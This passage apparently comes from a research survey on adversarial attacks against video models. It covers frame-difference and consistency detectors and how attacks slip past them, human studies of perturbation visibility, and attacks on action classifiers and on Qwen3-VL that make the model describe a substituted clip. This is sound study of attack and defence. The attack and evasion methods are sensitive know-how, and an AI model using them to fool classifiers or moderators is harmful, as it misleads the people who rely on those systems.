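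|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, sparse | 83.62% | 92.86% |
| UCF-101, dense | 83.46% | 88.25% |
| Jester, sparse | 75.9% | 80.7% |

For comparison, Thakur and Li trained the same kind of network on the original frames, with the same noise. It detected 52.31% of frames under the sparse attack and 51.12% under the dense one, about what guessing would give. A small network couldn't find the perturbation in a whole picture but usually could once subtraction had removed most of the picture. The range of noise strengths also mattered. With σ fixed at 0.01, the detector still found 80.12% of frames under the sparse attack but only 64.65% under the dense one.

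The detector catches a smaller share of attacked videos than its detection rate on single frames would suggest. In a densely attacked clip, all 40 frames are perturbed. If the detector had an independent 83% chance of catching each one, it would almost never catch fewer than three, yet it missed about 12% of these videos. Its misses seem to cluster in certain clips, where it fails to detect the perturbation in nearly every frame.

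The threshold of three flags is a compromise, since Thakur and Li found that a lower one caught too many clean videos and a higher one missed too many attacked ones. False flags accumulate over a clip, so if the network flagged 5% of clean frames at random, about a third of clean 40-frame videos would reach the threshold.

A perturbation that repeats on every frame would defeat PAT, however it was trained. Apart from the effects of clipping, the transition frames of such a video are identical to those of the clean one, so the network receives the same input and gives the same output. Neither of the two attacks tested was of this kind. The sparse attack is nearly the opposite, because it places perturbed frames among clean ones, which creates abrupt changes.

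### Other detectors and ways around them

PAT compares pixels, while other detectors compare a model's outputs on neighbouring frames. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used optical flow to build a substitute for a frame from the frames before it, then ran the target model on both. If the outputs disagree, the real frame is probably adversarial. The idea is that moving and blending pixels will tend to break a perturbation but leave an ordinary scene recognisable.

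Xiao and colleagues reported detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames. The detection rate hardly changed when they tested an attacker who knew about the detector and designed the perturbation to evade it. Another early detector flags a frame when its label differs from those of neighbouring frames, but *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that the detector's developers evaluated it only against black-box attacks.

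Thakur and Li compared these methods by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked video a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On UCF-101, they listed AdvIT at 0.97 for the sparse attack and PAT at 0.976, a gap too small to mean much. The label-comparing detector had an AUC of 0.77 on a mixture of attacks.

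AdvIT performed much worse in an independent test. In *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) attacked four action-recognition networks in four ways, using clips from Kinetics-400, a large dataset of human action videos. They compared AdvIT with their own detector, which uses CLIP to measure how well the frames match each possible label and flags an attack when CLIP's result differs from that of the network under attack.

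| Attack | AdvIT, AUC over four networks | CLIP-based detector, AUC over four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step attack on every frame | 0.842–0.970 | 0.934–0.970 |
| One-step attack on every frame | 0.384–0.513 | 0.837–0.951 |
| Attack on a single frame | 0.370–0.581 | 0.876–0.935 |
| Flickering tint | 0.252–0.540 | 0.870–0.906 |

An AUC of 0.252 is worse than guessing, since AdvIT rated most clean videos as more suspicious than the attacked ones. The reason is probably how confident the fooled networks were. The many-step attack left them with an average confidence above 90% in the wrong label, so a substitute frame that broke the perturbation changed the output a lot. Pony and colleagues' flickering attack left them with an average confidence between 6% and 39%, so the output had less room to change. Mumcu and Yilmaz also found that AdvIT did badly when they weakened the many-step attack,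 which is a problem for a method meant to catch perturbations that people can't see.

The single-frame result is weak evidence about pixel differences, because AdvIT's trouble there probably comes from its reliance on the model's output. Subtracting consecutive frames should reveal one altered frame among clean ones. The flickering tint is a harder case for both approaches. In a consecutive-frame difference, it would appear as an even change in colour over the still parts of the picture, and Pony and colleagues note that changes in lighting do the same in natural videos. A detector could measure the colour change perfectly and still be unable to distinguish an attack from a passing cloud.

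None of the four attacks in that comparison was designed to get past a consistency check. *StyleFool* (2022) comes closer. It fools classifiers by giving a whole clip a new visual style, which is far from a small perturbation, and it penalises changes in style between frames. It evaded AdvIT better than the attacks it was compared with, which the paper attributes to the penalty on temporal change. AdvIT had resisted an attacker who optimised against it in the adaptive test by Xiao and colleagues, but that didn't guarantee resistance to a smoother kind of attack.

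Averaging neighbouring frames reduces the frame-to-frame changes that subtraction exposes, so smoothing a video over time can strip out a perturbation added to protect it. For the still pixel with +2, −2, +2, the average over three frames leaves a perturbation of about 0.7 levels, while a constant +2 stays at 2. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) tested three such filters on videos whose owners want to keep generative models from learning their appearance. The paper scored how well the model reproduced the person's identity. When the perturbation was computed for each video without regard to consistency over time, filtering raised the score from 0.001 to around 0.5, which meant the protection was gone. The score stayed around 0.10 when the perturbation was designed to be consistent.

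An owner therefore has a practical reason to choose a perturbation that changes little over time. Such a perturbation is also harder to find by subtracting frames. Attackers have a reason to choose one that changes a lot. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) builds one perturbation for many videos by making an image network's internal features differ as much as possible between neighbouring frames, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) adds a similar term to its attack on large pretrained video models. Different features don't guarantee different pixels, but a frame difference probably still exposes these perturbations more easily than constant ones.

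An attack may also be weaker if its pattern stays the same on every frame. An attacker who can only query a classifier has to estimate which changes would mislead it most. In *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) found that this estimate was better when they let a noise pattern move and change size over the clip than when they repeated it unchanged on every frame.

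*USAD* (2026) detects perturbations without comparing neighbouring frames. It treats the frames of a clip as a sample and uses a statistical test to check whether they come from the same distribution as clean frames showing the same kind of action. The paper argues that small shifts in many frames add up to a signal strong enough for such a test to detect. Because the method doesn't subtract frames, a constant pattern wouldn't cancel, and might be easier to detect as it accumulates over the sample. However, the paper tests it on only 65 UCF-101 videos of two actions, applying eye make-up and archery, and only against a sparse attack. The method also needs clean frames for comparison, though not the original video.

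### Display gain

A perturbation of a few levels is almost black when printed as a difference image, so researchers often multiply it by a factor called the display gain before showing it. Li and colleagues limit their changes to 10 levels out of 255 and print them at a gain of 10. The largest changes therefore appear as 100 levels, and a pattern that is hard to make out in the perturbed frame is easy to see in the figure beside it.

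Gain changes the figure but not the video. The still pixel with a consecutive difference of 4 would appear as 16 at a gain of 4 and as 40 at a gain of 10. Some plotting software also stretches every image to fill the available range, which can make a change of one level look like a change of fifty. A reader who doesn't know the gain can see the shape of the perturbation but can't judge its strength.

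A difference image with no gain can look blank even when the change is easy to see in the video. On a standard display, a pixel at level 8 on a black background gives off about 0.05% of the light of a white one. Adding the same eight levels to a mid-grey wall makes it about 14% brighter. If that change covers the wall and comes and goes several times a second, viewers will notice it.

Taking absolute values removes more information. The differences −4 and +4 both become 4, so a perturbation that reverses at every frame looks steady in a row of absolute difference images.

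The difference between a video and its matching original proves that the video was changed, and shows which pixels changed and, if the gain is known, by how much. The difference between consecutive frames proves less, because an unexplained change could come from the camera, the lighting or compression. PAT has this limitation too. It was trained to flag Gaussian noise, which is mostly harmless to a classifier, so a flagged frame may well be noisy without being adversarial.

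Neither kind of difference image measures a perturbation's effect on a model or a viewer. Suppose an attacker adds eight levels to every pixel value in a clip, and someone else randomly adds or subtracts eight levels at each value. If no values are clipped, the absolute differences between the clean and perturbed clips are identical, an even dark grey in every frame. But the first clip looks slightly brighter, while the second is covered in flickering grain. Randomly flipping the signs of a perturbation aligned with a model's weights can likewise remove most of its effect on the model without changing the absolute difference image.

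## What viewers notice in still frames and in moving video

A difference image shows where a perturbation lies and how strong it is, but only a test with people can show whether anyone sees it. Researchers have mostly run such tests on photographs. Alert viewers almost always miss a change of one level, but they have caught from a quarter to over four fifths of changes of eight levels. Tests with moving video are rarer. In one, viewers missed changes of up to 16 levels that lasted for a single frame, but easily noticed a tint that flickered through the whole clip.

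### Picking out altered photographs

For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, researchers recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each person first saw a clean photograph and one altered at 8/255, then another clean photograph and one altered at 1/255, to show that the task could be hard. They then judged whether each of 50 bird photographs was perturbed. The set contained ten photographs in five versions each: clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

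Participants did poorly at small perturbation budgets and almost always missed the faintest changes. They flagged most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

The 80% detection rate looks like real detection, though it would mean little if participants had flagged clean pictures just as often. Four fifths of the pictures were altered, and someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught them all. The participants can't have done that, because they missed some of the faintest changes. If they seldom flagged pictures at 1/255, they probably seldom flagged clean ones either.

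The paper suggests that even untrained operators could usually identify the cause when a model fails on a picture altered at 8/255. This is slightly overstated, because the participants had just seen an example of the perturbation and knew more were coming. An operator on an ordinary day would have neither advantage.

People did much worse at the same budget in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on commercial models that describe pictures. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them clean, as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users.

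| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | about 60% |

According to the paper, the first row means that 58% of the altered images pass a human check. But a false-alarm rate of 2% suggests that these viewers answered "perturbed" only when they were nearly sure. Some of the images they passed may have looked slightly odd to them.

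Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that the viewer answers "perturbed" when this impression passes a personal cutoff. If the impressions from clean and altered pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

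d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. At 16/255, d′ is −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85. At 8/255 it is −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88. A viewer with the same eyesight but no leaning towards either answer would be right about 82% of the time at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. These are rough estimates, since the percentages pool many people and pictures, but they suggest that a moderator who could tolerate more false alarms would catch well over 42% of the images at the larger budget.

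Caution probably explains only part of the gap between 27.4% here and over 80% in the bird survey. The bird survey's participants saw each photograph in five versions, so they could learn from a strongly altered copy what to look for in a weaker one, and could compare it with the clean copy. The attacks also leave different patterns, which are easier to see in some photographs than in others. For example, noise is easier to see in the large smooth areas of an out-of-focus background behind a bird. A budget of 8/255 therefore doesn't by itself determine whether viewers will notice the perturbation.

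### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

M-Attack-V2's developers also compared four attacks at the same perturbation budget, 16/255, in a test with ten participants. Each participant saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Average change per value in the main experiments | Share of its images picked |
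|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | about 14 levels | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | about 15 levels | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 10 levels | 32% |
| M-Attack | about 8 levels | 30% |

Each participant had to pick exactly 20 images, so the four shares must average 50%, and a conspicuous attack lowers the figures for the others. The shares therefore rank the attacks but don't measure detection rates. All four attacks had the same budget, so the budget can't explain the ranking. The ranking doesn't quite match the average change in pixel values either, since SSA-CWA changed them slightly more than AnyAttack, but people picked its images far less often.

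Sen and colleagues had people strengthen a change until they could just see it, and the results help to explain such differences. Some of the patterns altered 288 values in a photograph of a panda. The median viewer stopped at 57.5 levels when these were the red values of 288 scattered pixels, but at 31 when they were all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels. Changing a pixel's three values together changes its brightness more, and people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour.

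Altering more of the picture can make a change harder to see. On the same panda, viewers noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels. They needed 9.5 levels when the change covered the whole picture, which has almost nine times as many pixels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda made the square's edge stand out.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, measured how bad perturbations look rather than when they first become visible. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered pictures. In a laboratory, eighteen people with tested eyesight and colour vision rated each picture beside the original, which was always on the left. The scale ran from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible", and 4 meant that people could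 see the change but didn't mind it.

Fezza and colleagues then checked how closely various automatic measures followed the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and the rank correlation depends only on the order of the pictures.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, a model of how people see distortions | 0.977 | 0.973 |
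| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Square root of the summed squared changes | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Number of altered pixels | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.517 | 0.645 |

The largest change to any single value, which is what a budget limits, predicted the ratings worst of the 18 measures tested. This is unsurprising because the test mixed attacks that change nearly every value by the full budget with attacks that change a few values a lot and leave most of the picture almost untouched. The largest change can be the same for both kinds.

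PSNR and structural similarity correlate well with the ratings here, although Sen and colleagues found that structural similarity didn't fit their viewers' responses. The two experiments test a measure differently. Fezza and colleagues included everything from invisible changes to ruined pictures, so any score that tracks overall damage will correlate with the ratings. All six attacks also use a network's gradients and may leave fairly similar noise. Sen and colleagues compared only changes at the edge of visibility, with very different shapes. A good correlation over the whole scale therefore doesn't establish a PSNR above which a perturbation becomes invisible.

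### One altered frame in a moving clip

These viewers all had time to look around a still image. An attacker can deny video viewers that time by perturbing a single frame. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of attack in *Just One Moment* on three action-recognition networks, with full access to each, using 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400. They computed the perturbation in 30 small steps and placed it in the frame where it was most effective.

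| Network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

The table gives the share of clips that the networks mislabelled. In one example, a clip of someone arranging flowers became "peeling apples".

One frame out of 32 can have so much influence because the networks don't use all frames equally. The first layer of I3D combines five neighbouring frames at a time and advances two frames at each step. The next layer keeps only every second result, which reduces the 32 frames to eight sets of features. The last frame in each group of five has by far the largest weights, with an average size of 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other four. Every fourth frame, from the 3rd to the 31st, is therefore much easier to attack than the frames in between.

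SlowFast has a similar weakness for a different reason. One of its two branches processes all 32 frames and the other processes only every fourth, so a perturbation in one of the eight shared frames affects both. The third network, ir-CSN, treats its frames more evenly and is vulnerable at nearly every one. At 16/255, the attack fooled it at least 75.4% of the time, whichever frame Hwang and colleagues perturbed. An attacker can find the weak frames without computing gradients, by adding strong random noise to one frame at a time in about 100 clips and seeing which positions cause the most errors.

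Hwang and colleagues then tested whether people could see the perturbations. They made 48 altered clips from four videos, four budgets and three networks. Fifteen people watched each original and its altered version in random order, for three seconds each, with a grey screen between them. They then answered whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, to measure how often people reported a difference that wasn't there. The participants also did the task with the altered frame as a still picture, shown for two seconds.

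Viewers could easily tell frames with larger perturbation budgets from the originals when they saw them as stills, and detection rose with the budget. When the frames played in video clips, viewers reported a difference less often than they did for two identical clips. They probably couldn't see the change, and their few positive answers were probably guesses. The 15 participants each judged 12 clips at each budget, and those 180 answers are enough to rule out easy detection. But the clips came from only four scenes, and viewers might have noticed the perturbation in a plainer or stiller video.

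The same people easily detected the flickering tint that Pony and colleagues used, though Pony and colleagues had judged for themselves how noticeable it was. The tint changes throughout the clip, unlike the one-frame perturbation.

### Why playback hides a single frame

Hwang and colleagues attribute the result to the short exposure. A frame lasts 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second and 40 milliseconds at 25. Such a short exposure could hide a perturbation in several ways, given what is known about human vision.

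The eye and brain pool light over roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for an ordinary screen, and longer for fine patterns. At 30 frames a second, the altered frame is one of three in a 100-millisecond window, so a change of 16 levels has about as much effect as a steady change of a little over 5, and a change of 8 levels about as much as 2.7. This is only an approximation, but it brings the perturbation most of the way down to the sizes that people miss in photographs.

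The next frame also makes the noise harder to see. A brief picture is harder to see when another immediately follows it in the same place, an effect vision scientists call backward masking. In a clip, the clean frame that follows has the same edges and textures as the altered one and much higher contrast than the noise.

Viewers also have no time to search the altered frame. People move their eyes about three or four times a second, so they get six to eight looks at a still picture shown for two seconds. They get only one look at an altered frame in a video, and they don't know when it's coming. If something in the scene is moving, most of what changes between frames is unrelated to the perturbation.

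The position of the altered frame in the clip may also affect whether viewers notice it. The best frame for attacking ir-CSN was the first. If that was also the first frame participants saw after the grey screen, the sudden appearance of the whole scene would have helped to hide the perturbation.

This result does not apply to every change that lasts one frame. If a perturbation brightened a uniform mid-grey picture by 16 levels, the light from a standard display would jump by about 30% for a thirtieth of a second, and a viewer would very probably see a blink. The perturbations in this test were fine patterns with both positive and negative values, which leave the overall brightness almost unchanged. The result also does not apply to the 15-cycle flicker described earlier, which repeats throughout the clip.

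Software that subtracts consecutive frames could still find the altered frame, even though viewers miss it.

Participants in the viewer test judged only clips with one altered frame and at most 16 levels of change, which is the most favourable version of the attack. Hwang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, which work on clips the attacker hasn't seen but needed budgets of 32/255 to 64/255. An attacker on a live stream also doesn't know where the network will start reading, so the researchers perturbed four frames in every 32, spaced so that one always lands on a weak position. This fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time when they computed the perturbation from 1,000 videos. At 30 frames a second, the cycle repeats about once a second, and each burst lasts 133 milliseconds if the four frames are consecutive. The viewer test doesn't show that anyone would miss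 this stronger version.

### Changes that viewers see but accept

Some attacks don't try to hide the change. *StyleFool* picks a style image whose main colours are close to those of the clip, transfers its colours and texture to every frame, and then adds a smaller perturbation to complete the attack. The paper calls the result "observable but imperceptible", which makes sense only if "imperceptible" means that viewers don't suspect tampering.

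The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one of two tests, participants rated how natural clean and altered videos looked. They rated the altered videos natural 51% of the time and the clean ones 57%. A statistical comparison of the full ratings gave p = 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the two kinds of video looked equally natural. That is slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, but it doesn't show that they looked equally natural. The clean videos were also a weak standard for comparison, since participants gave them the top rating of "very natural" only 15% of the time.

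The other test put an altered video with a clean one and asked which was real.

| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Correctly told the two apart | 32% |
| Chose the wrong way round | 31% |
| Both are real | 25% |
| Both are unreal | 4% |
| Couldn't judge | 8% |

Viewers had more than two possible answers, so 50% is the wrong baseline for the paper's claim that 32% is well below random guessing. Among people who named one video as real and the other as altered, right and wrong answers were almost equally common, so they were either guessing or using cues unrelated to the attack. This is good evidence that viewers couldn't identify the altered video as the fake.

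StyleFool's viewers may still have seen a difference between the original and altered clips, since a person can see that one clip is warmer without knowing which came from the camera. To measure visibility, the researchers would have needed to ask whether the videos looked the same, as Hwang and colleagues did. But StyleFool's question may be more relevant to someone trying to get a banned video past a human moderator, because the moderator has never seen the original.

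### What each test can establish

The tests differ in what viewers could compare, what they knew and what they had to decide. These choices determine which meaning of "imperceptible" a result supports.

| Test | What viewers saw | Task | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird survey | Stills, with other versions of the same photograph in the set | Say whether each is perturbed, after seeing examples | Invisible in a paused frame to an alert viewer |
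| M-Attack-V2 against clean images | Stills in random order | Label each as perturbed or clean | Invisible in a paused frame to an alert viewer |
| Sen and colleagues | One still that changes in strength, with the original a few key presses away | Stop when a change is just noticeable | Invisible in comparison with the original |
| Fezza and colleagues | Altered still beside the original | Rate how visible and annoying the change is | Invisible, or at least tolerable, in comparison with the original |
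| Hwang and colleagues | Original and altered version in turn, as stills and as clips | Say whether they differ | Invisible in comparison with the original, paused and playing |
| *StyleFool*, ratings | Clean and altered clips | Rate how natural each looks | Not recognised as tampering |
| *StyleFool*, pairs | A clean and an altered clip | Say which is real | Not recognised as tampering |

Viewers usually notice a perturbation most easily when they can compare the clip with the original, so a change they miss in that comparison would probably also go unnoticed in the altered clip alone. People easily detected the flickering tint with the original for comparison, but that doesn't show they would have questioned it if they had seen only the altered clip.

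How viewers compare the pictures also matters. With two pictures side by side, they can look back and forth at the same detail. Hwang and colleagues made participants rely on memory, and the grey screen removed the sudden jump that makes a small difference obvious when one picture directly replaces another. In the study by Sen and colleagues, each key press changed the picture in place, so viewers may have found it easier to notice when the picture changed than what had changed.

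Viewers also notice more alterations when they are warned. Everyone in the bird survey and the M-Attack-V2 test knew that some pictures were altered, so their results are closer to what a suspicious moderator would notice than to what an ordinary audience would. In the phone-screenshot test described earlier, nobody mentioned the change until the researchers told them where to look. An attacker who only needs to get past casual viewers may therefore be able to alter a picture more than these studies suggest. An artist who wants clients to see clean work can alter it less, because clients look closely.

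The screen and viewing distance can affect how visible a perturbation is. Fezza and colleagues seated people in front of a 27-inch monitor at about seven times the picture height. Sitting closer or enlarging the picture would make fine noise easier to see, as with the one-pixel stripes described earlier. In an online survey, participants choose the screen, its brightness and how far away they sit. Sen and colleagues had no participants on phones, but people on laptops and tablets can still move closer to the screen.

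Online surveys can also weaken the perturbation before anyone sees it, because websites often compress uploaded pictures and videos, and compression discards fine, faint detail first. For example, a JPEG file at the common quality setting of 75 rounds the brightness of the finest patterns in each small block to multiples of about 50. Random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by 8 levels typically contributes only about 8 to each of those patterns, so nearly all of the finest part of the noise disappears, though much of the coarser part survives. If a researcher gives the model the original file and the viewers a compressed one, the two results are for different perturbations.

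Many clips in the datasets that StyleFool used already show compression marks and blur. These faults can hide an attack, and they also make clean clips look less natural. Viewers might be harder to fool with sharp, modern footage on a large screen.

Tests of perturbed video with viewers are still scarce in 2025 and 2026. The main recent one, by Hu and colleagues, measures whether protected face videos arouse suspicion, so like StyleFool's survey it is not a test of visibility. None of the clip tests in the table covers the most common kind of attack on video models, which adds a few levels of fine noise to every frame. Results from stills can't show how visible this noise is in video. At 8/255, it might be harder to see than in a photograph because each frame passes so quickly, or easier because the changes between frames look like shimmering grain. Passananti and colleagues come closer to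 this case by asking viewers how noticeable protective perturbations are when they run through a whole clip.

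## Measurements on models that label or describe video

Models that label or describe video can fail on changes that viewers almost always miss. The size of the change needed depends on what the attacker knows about the model and how many videos the perturbation has to work on. An attacker with full access to a model can sometimes mislead it about a particular clip by changing pixel values by one level. Perturbations meant to work on many videos, or on a model the attacker can't inspect, have usually changed pixel values by ten levels or more.

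### Altered frames that affect later ones

The first experiments on action classifiers tested how much of a clip an attacker has to change. Wei and colleagues attacked networks that process video in two stages. An image network turns each frame into a list of features, then a recurrent network processes the lists in order, updating its memory at each frame. Perturbing an early frame can alter this memory and so change how the network labels later, unmodified frames.

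Wei and colleagues wanted to leave most frames unchanged, so they penalised the sum ‖δ_1‖ + ‖δ_2‖ + … + ‖δ_T‖, where ‖δ_t‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes in frame t. This penalty tends to reduce the perturbation to zero in whole frames. In a clip of a crawling baby, the perturbation had almost vanished from the last 20 frames, but the network still labelled them wrongly.

They then restricted the perturbation to the first few frames of each 40-frame clip:

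| Frames altered | Clips mislabelled | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The attack needed larger changes when it altered fewer frames, and its effect could fade. In one of four example clips with eight altered frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

Networks with longer memories were easier to attack. When Wei and colleagues altered the first 20 frames, they fooled two recurrent networks designed to retain information (LSTM and GRU) on every clip, and a simpler recurrent network on 95.2%. They also fooled a version with no memory, which averages the frames' features, on 87.3%. Memory therefore helps a perturbation spread, but an attacker who can alter half the frames can usually succeed without it.

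### One pattern on every frame

C3D, an action classifier, reads video in groups of 16 frames. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) showed that the perturbation that works best for a frame depends on the frame's position in its group. When the same frame was fifth in one group and ninth in another, the perturbations computed for it had a correlation of only 0.39. An attacker on a live stream can't know a frame's position, because they can't tell where each group will start.

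In one study, researchers trained a network to generate a single perturbation for all clips of a chosen action, changing no pixel value by more than 10 levels. They also wanted the video classifier C3D to keep labelling other actions correctly, since an operator would soon notice a system that got everything wrong. For the action "applying lipstick", a perturbation trained without this second aim fooled C3D on 84.01% of lipstick clips, but C3D labelled only 45.2% of other clips correctly. Training with both aims raised C3D's accuracy on other clips to 88.03% and left the success rate on lipstick clips almost unchanged.

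Those figures apply when the perturbation and the classifier start on the same frame. Averaged over all starting positions, the success rate on lipstick clips fell to 68.26%. The researchers raised it to 84% by shifting the perturbation by a random number of frames during training, moving any frames pushed off one end to the other.

The shifted perturbations for lipstick clips looked much the same in every frame, so Li, Song and colleagues tried using a single pattern for all frames. They also tested two hand gestures from the Jester dataset. The table gives the share of clips of the chosen action that C3D mislabelled.

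| Chosen action | Pattern that may vary over 16 frames | Same pattern on every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 84% | 87.58% |
| Sliding hand right | 85.14% | 84.64% |
| Shaking hand | 79.03% | 70.92% |

The first row shows that the attack on lipstick clips didn't need to change over time. The repeated pattern's small advantage probably comes from training rather than from repetition, because training could have made the varying pattern repeat too. A single frame with a face and a lipstick is enough to identify the action, whereas a shaking hand is recognisable mainly by its movement. Sliding a hand also involves movement, but Jester has a very similar gesture, sliding two fingers right, so the pattern may only have needed to change how the hand looked.

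With the repeated lipstick pattern, C3D labelled 83.37% of the other clips correctly, compared with 96.1% in the clean dataset. The pattern for the shaking hand left only 54.83% of other gestures correctly labelled, so an operator would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

A pattern repeated in every frame adds no flicker or differences between consecutive frames, but it might be visible as a static layer over a moving scene. Li, Song and colleagues call their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible", but they base this on printed frames and didn't test viewers.

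### A tint that changes from frame to frame

Pony and colleagues restricted the perturbation in the opposite way. Their tint is a single colour offset per frame, so all its detail is in how the colour changes over time. They describe each perturbation with two averages over its T frames and three colours:

thickness = (1 / 3T) · Σ |δ_t|

roughness = (1 / 3T) · Σ |δ_t − δ_(t−1)|

Thickness is the average size of the offset and roughness is its average change between consecutive frames. Both are percentages of the intensity range. A tint that alternates between +2 and −2 levels has a thickness of 2 levels (0.78%) and a roughness of 4 levels (1.57%). A constant tint of +2 levels has the same thickness but zero roughness.

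Pony and colleagues computed the offsets by minimising the sum of an attack term and two penalties. The attack term falls to zero once the probability of some wrong label exceeds that of the right one by a set margin, leaving only the penalties to minimise. The first penalty is the average squared offset, which keeps the tint faint. The second adds the average squared change between frames to the average square of δ_(t−1) − 2δ_t + δ_(t+1), which is large when the tint jumps one way and straight back. Raising the weight on the first penalty makes the perturbation fainter, and raising the weight on the second makes it smoother.

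The two versions of the juggling clip described earlier show the trade-off. Pony and colleagues had picked the clip because it was hard to attack, and they computed each version with one penalty alone:

| Penalty | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 2.97% (7.6 levels) | 4.84% (12.3 levels) |
| Change over time only | 7.45% (19.0 levels) | 2.20% (5.6 levels) |

Roughness can be at most twice the thickness, which happens when the tint reverses completely at every frame. In the fainter version, roughness is 1.6 times the thickness, so the tint reverses at almost every frame. In the smoother version, it is 0.3 times the thickness, so the tint changes slowly. Both versions fooled I3D. Pony and colleagues found the smoother version less noticeable even though it was two and a half times as thick, probably because of this slow change.

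Their impression probably also depends on seeing the clip alone. Next to the original, a tint averaging 19 levels would be obvious no matter how slowly it changed.

The perturbation also had to be much stronger when one pattern had to serve many videos. These are the results for I3D:

| Pattern made for | Clips mislabelled | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
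| All clips of one action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| All clips | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All clips, starting at any frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

A thickness of 1.0% is about 2.6 levels, and 15.5% is about 40. A pattern made for one clip can shift that clip to whichever wrong label is close, but a universal pattern has to move clips from 400 categories across different boundaries with the same 270 numbers. The universal pattern's roughness is about equal to its thickness, as it would be if the tint's sign were random at every frame. A viewer would almost certainly notice changes of 40 levels between frames.

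Strong flicker confuses a classifier even without careful design. Pony and colleagues shuffled the values of the universal pattern between frames and colours, which kept their sizes but destroyed their order. With each offset capped at 20% of the range, the shuffled pattern fooled I3D on 42.0% of clips and the original on 93.0%. The order of the tints therefore made the difference on about half the clips, and strong flicker alone could explain many of the other clips that were fooled. At a cap of 5%, the shuffled pattern fooled I3D on 11.9% of clips and the original on 26.2%.

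The same comparison with a shuffled pattern helps in judging transfer. At the 20% cap, a pattern computed on the network R(2+1)D fooled another network, R3D, on 74.6% of clips. R3D's own pattern fooled it on 90.3% of clips, and on 57.6% when shuffled. The transferred pattern's success rate was therefore only about 17 percentage points higher than that of disordered flicker.

Because the tint covers the whole frame, a lamp can produce it. Pony and colleagues filmed someone ironing under a colour-changing LED bulb that played a pattern computed for that scene, and I3D labelled the action "drawing". The label changed only after the network's 90-frame input had filled with affected frames. A lamp pattern designed to work in any scene was visible to people. Pony and colleagues suggest using such patterns where nobody is watching, or where a person who sees the flicker wouldn't connect it with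 an attack.

### Replacing the content of a description

Recent video-language models answer questions about a clip, so an attacker can try to change a whole description. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested this on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL. They believe it is the first large measurement of how often an attacker can make such a model describe specific content in place of what the video shows. Earlier work on these models had mostly tried to make the answers worse, without choosing what they would say.

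Qwen3-VL samples frames from the video and groups them into pairs. An encoder divides each pair into blocks and turns each block into tokens, which are lists of numbers. The language part of the model receives these tokens along with the question, and they are its only information about the video. Each token's position corresponds to a fixed place on the screen.

The attack uses a source clip, which the attacker alters, and a target clip, whose content the model should describe instead. The attacker adjusts the source's pixels, within the budget, to make each of its tokens as similar as possible to the token at the same position in the target. This adds information about the target and removes information about the source. The attack is white-box because it uses gradients through the encoder.

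Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar made 128 pairs from 152 five-second clips in MSVD, a collection of short videos with written descriptions. The pairs ranged from closely related subjects to unrelated ones. At two frames a second, Qwen3-VL sampled ten frames from each clip. The researchers then asked four questions about each altered video, each in a new conversation:

- What is the main object or activity?
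- Describe the video in one sentence.
- Does it contain the target's subject?
- Does it contain the source's subject?

An attack counted as a complete replacement only if the model named the target, confirmed that it was there and denied that the source was. All four answers also had to be proper language. That was the only requirement for the fourth, a one-sentence description, because the model's main subject can vary.

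| Input | Budget | Complete replacement | False content confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
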